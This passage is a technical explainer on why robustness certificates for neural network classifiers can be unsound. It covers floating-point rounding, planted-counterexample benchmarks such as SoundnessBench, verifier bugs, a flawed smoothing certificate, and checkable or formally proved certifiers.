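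The method calculates both limits layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by about its Lipschitz constant, and it adds a new error. For a layer with n inputs, the new error is roughly proportional to n × u × (size of the inputs), where u is the largest relative error of one operation. In 32 bits, u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. In 16 bits, u is 2⁻¹¹. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, n × u is then 1.5, so the limits become useless and the method certifies nothing.

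In the altered small network, one rounding near 4,000,000 can be off by 0.125. The test must allow for this error at both the original input and the altered input, for a total of 0.25. That is more than C's lead of 0.22, so the test rejects the certificate. It also rejected all the false certificates that Murray had found, and certified nothing at the usual radii for the three manipulated image classifiers.

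The table gives the resources needed for six ordinary networks. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, used here with either 62 or 47 classes, and HIGGS is a two-class particle physics task.

| Dataset and Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
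| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The last column uses an extra 64-bit run of the network to measure how far rounding has moved the 32-bit result at x and how large the values inside the network are. These measurements replace pessimistic bounds, but the extra run is practical only before deployment.

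The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its certified accuracy, while the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same architecture, loses less than one percentage point. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, whereas K_j ε grows only with the radius. The average Euclidean length of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The method therefore performs worst when the radius is small and the image is large.

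### Verifiers that prove false statements

Developers usually test a program on problems with known answers, but the answer to a hard verification problem is often unknown, because one tool reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. These results turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

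Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built problems whose answer is known to them but hard for a verifier to find. They trained 26 small networks on random data with two classes. The inputs had between 10 and 75 values, and the largest change was 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 20 random inputs with random labels, far enough apart that their perturbation sets did not overlap.
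2. For ten of these inputs, they picked a point near a corner of the perturbation set and gave it the opposite label.
3. They trained the network to misclassify these ten points by a small margin, aiming for 0.01, while adversarial training removed other errors around all 20 inputs.
4. They discarded every planted point that the network classified correctly, and every input on which a strong attack succeeded.

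The third step is difficult because its two aims conflict and because correcting the network at one altered input tends to cause an error at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the altered inputs from the last 300 rounds together. The fourth step used two attacks, AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, so the attacks had only a tiny region to find.

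A sound verifier can never certify any of these 206 inputs. The table shows how many each one certified.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting units | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting input ranges | 7 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting units | 10 | Two with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting input ranges | 4 | Two with average pooling |
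| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | One with tanh units, two vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 | – |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library called auto_LiRPA to calculate their bounds. An average pooling layer replaces each small square of values with its average, and the library assumed that the step from one square to the next always equals the width of a square. When this was false, it returned wrong bounds without a warning. Agreement between two verifiers would normally count as confirmation, but here it came from shared code. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Nobody has found the cause of Marabou's errors, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver again.

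A zero in the table does not show that a verifier is free of bugs, because a verifier also scores zero if it cannot prove anything. Neither PyRAT nor the 2024 version of Marabou supports the transformers, for example. The benchmark can reveal bugs only in the kinds of layer it contains.

### What the competition can detect

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for a false proof only if some tool submits a valid counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns the same points as a true one. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT, the tool with ten wrong answers in 2026, already checked its bounds against sampled runs of the network. Such samples can easily miss a small region where the bounds are wrong.

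The 2026 tolerance rule protects proofs from counterexamples that narrowly miss. This is fair to verifiers that reason about exact numbers, but it means the competition hardly tests whether a proof holds for the rounded network. The reference run always uses the same version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks, and the organisers concede that another implementation might give a different verdict at the same point.

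A tool can also prove the wrong property because it misreads the problem file. The older file format had no well-defined syntax or standard reader, so each team wrote its own reader, and the tools accepted slightly different files. For 2026, the format's developers released a version with a formal grammar and shared readers in several programming languages.

### A smoothing certificate based on the wrong share

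Randomised smoothing needs no verifier, but its proof can fail if someone puts the wrong probability into the formula. AuditVotes (Lai and co-workers, 2026) filters out noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure, then calculates a radius from the winning class's share of the votes among the remaining copies.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar showed in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026) that this radius can be too large. The formula by Cohen and colleagues bounds how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy copies can change as the input moves. The copies that the filter keeps and the classifier labels A form such a set. The share of A among the kept copies is that set's probability divided by the probability that the filter keeps a copy. The bound doesn't apply to this share, because the divisor also changes as the input moves. If the filter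 discards nine copies in ten and A gets 90% of the rest, the proof covers a probability of 0.09, not 0.9.

Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps copies below −1, which get class 0, and copies above 1, which get class 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1. Class 0 therefore has 57.6% of the kept copies, and the formula turns this share into a radius of 0.19. But the situation is symmetric around 0, so the prediction changes there, only 0.1 away. With the shares of all copies the formula gives

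½ × (Φ⁻¹(0.184) − Φ⁻¹(0.136)) = ½ × (−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1

which is the exact distance.

They then recalculated the certificates of the released CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25, keeping only copies with a confidence above 0.9. At a radius of 0.5, the original calculation gave a certified accuracy of 60.07%, while the valid calculation gave 32.02% for the same classifier. Ordinary smoothing, which has no filter, reached 39.17%. The filter therefore lowered certified accuracy by about 7 percentage points, although the original calculation had shown a gain of about 21.

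Khilji and colleagues also searched for false certificates. They fixed a set of 128 images before running the model, looked for points inside the claimed radius where the vote changes, and checked each candidate with fresh noisy copies. They confirmed a change for 12 images, so the published method gives false certificates for those images. The changes were all at distances greater than 86% of a lower limit on the claimed radius. The search could have missed other false certificates, and they don't treat 12 in 128 as an estimate for the whole dataset.

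The mistake is easy to overlook because dividing all the shares by the same number doesn't change which class wins. Fixing it requires no new computation, since the program has already counted the discarded copies.

### Attacking the certified inputs

The quickest check on a certifier is to attack the inputs it has certified. A single successful attack proves that something is wrong. The attack should run the network in the same software and number format as the deployed system, because an attack on a 64-bit copy would have missed the first backdoor by Szász and colleagues. The tester must also check the distance exactly, since a point that rounding has pushed just outside the radius does not refute the certificate. Murray confirmed all his pairs in exact arithmetic for this reason.

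Ordinary test images are not enough to check a certificate. Jia and Rinard found their false certificates by looking for inputs that the verifier could only just certify, and Tobler and colleagues exposed the flaw in Leino and co-workers' certifier by searching for an input with equal scores. Both searches targeted the certifier as much as the network. Attacks can still miss counterexamples, as AutoAttack did with all 206 in SoundnessBench.

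### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can save its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou does this. The proof is a tree of the verifier's case splits, and each leaf has a list of multipliers showing that its case contains no counterexample.

Take class B of the small network at a radius of 0.1, in the case where both hidden units are on. If this case contained a counterexample, it would satisfy

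z1 + z2 − 0.25 ≥ 0

0.1 − x1 ≥ 0

z1 − x1 − x2 = 0

z2 − x1 + x2 = 0

Multiplying these four lines by 1, 2, −1 and −1 and adding them cancels all the variables and leaves −0.05 on the left-hand side. But at a counterexample the left-hand side would have to be zero or more, because the two inequalities have positive multipliers and the equations contribute nothing. So there is no counterexample in this case. The verifier may have needed a lot of computation to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add, and to confirm that the cases in the tree cover the whole perturbation set.

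If rounding leads Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at one of the final cases and the user gets a warning. The checker doesn't depend on how Marabou chose its splits, and it never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable. But the proofs can be very large. A way to write a short proof for every robust network may well not exist, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory.

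The user now has to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker is a C++ program that uses floating point. It could therefore in principle repeat the kind of error it should catch. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a second checker that computes with exact numbers. Imandra is both a programming language and a system for proving theorems about programs, and they used it to prove that if their checker accepts a tree, the original problem has no counterexample. The proof covers the multipliers in each final case and shows that no split leaves out any inputs.

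They tested it on networks for collision avoidance (137 ReLU units) and robot navigation (32 ReLU units). On average, Marabou took five to six seconds per problem and its own checker took at most 0.03 seconds, while the Imandra checker took about 25 seconds for collision avoidance and 27 for robot navigation. Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs. However, these networks are tiny, and the researchers left out proofs of 5 megabytes or more. They also switched off some of Marabou's shortcuts because the Imandra checker doesn't support them. Nobody has shown that the approach works for an image classifier of practical size.

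A checked proof still depends on Imandra being correct and on the equations at the root of the tree describing the right network and perturbation set. Those equations are exact, so the theorem doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. Each verifier must also produce proofs in a form the checker can process, and most verifiers do not.

### Certifiers with a proof of correctness

Proving a whole verifier correct is close to infeasible because it is a large program written for speed, but a Lipschitz certifier is small enough to prove correct. Tobler and colleagues wrote theirs in Dafny, a language whose tools check that a program meets its specification. The specification covers both stages of the program. The first stage calculates upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, once for each network, and the second compares them with the network's scores for each input.

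The first stage needs care because nobody can calculate a weight matrix's constant exactly. A common method, power iteration, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small, and possibly a false certificate. Tobler and colleagues approach it from above. They use a simple bound, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is never less than the constant. Multiplying the matrix by its own transpose squares the constant, so they tighten the bound by doing this several times, applying the bound to the result, and taking square roots to undo the squaring. The bound stays at or above the true constant after every round. For the first layer of the small network, whose constant is √2, or about 1.414, the simple bound gives 2. One round reduces it to 1.682, two rounds to 1.542 and three to 1.477.

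Computing this in exact fractions took tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Murray runs the multiplications in 64-bit floating point and adds a proved limit on the rounding error. The whole network then takes 19.5 seconds, and the results agree with the exact ones to about ten digits.

Tobler and colleagues proved their program correct, but the proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers, and that assumption led to the 24 false MNIST certificates. Murray's proofs account for rounding in the network. He checked them in the proof assistant Rocq, assuming a few standard properties of matrices without proof. But no proof covers the program he tested, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. When it ignores rounding, it reproduces the Dafny certifier's results on the three image classifiers, and Murray audited the rest of the code by hand.

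Murray used AI tools to write both the proofs and the program. This matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and he had to inspect only the definitions, assumptions and theorem statements. The Python program has no such check. His guarantee also assumes a particular standard of floating-point arithmetic. TensorFlow, a widely used library, departs from that standard by setting extremely small numbers to zero, so he ran the networks with other software. He has extended the theory to cover this behaviour on paper but not in Rocq.

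A more direct approach would be to verify the code that runs the network, including every rounding step. General tools for proving C programs correct can account for floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.
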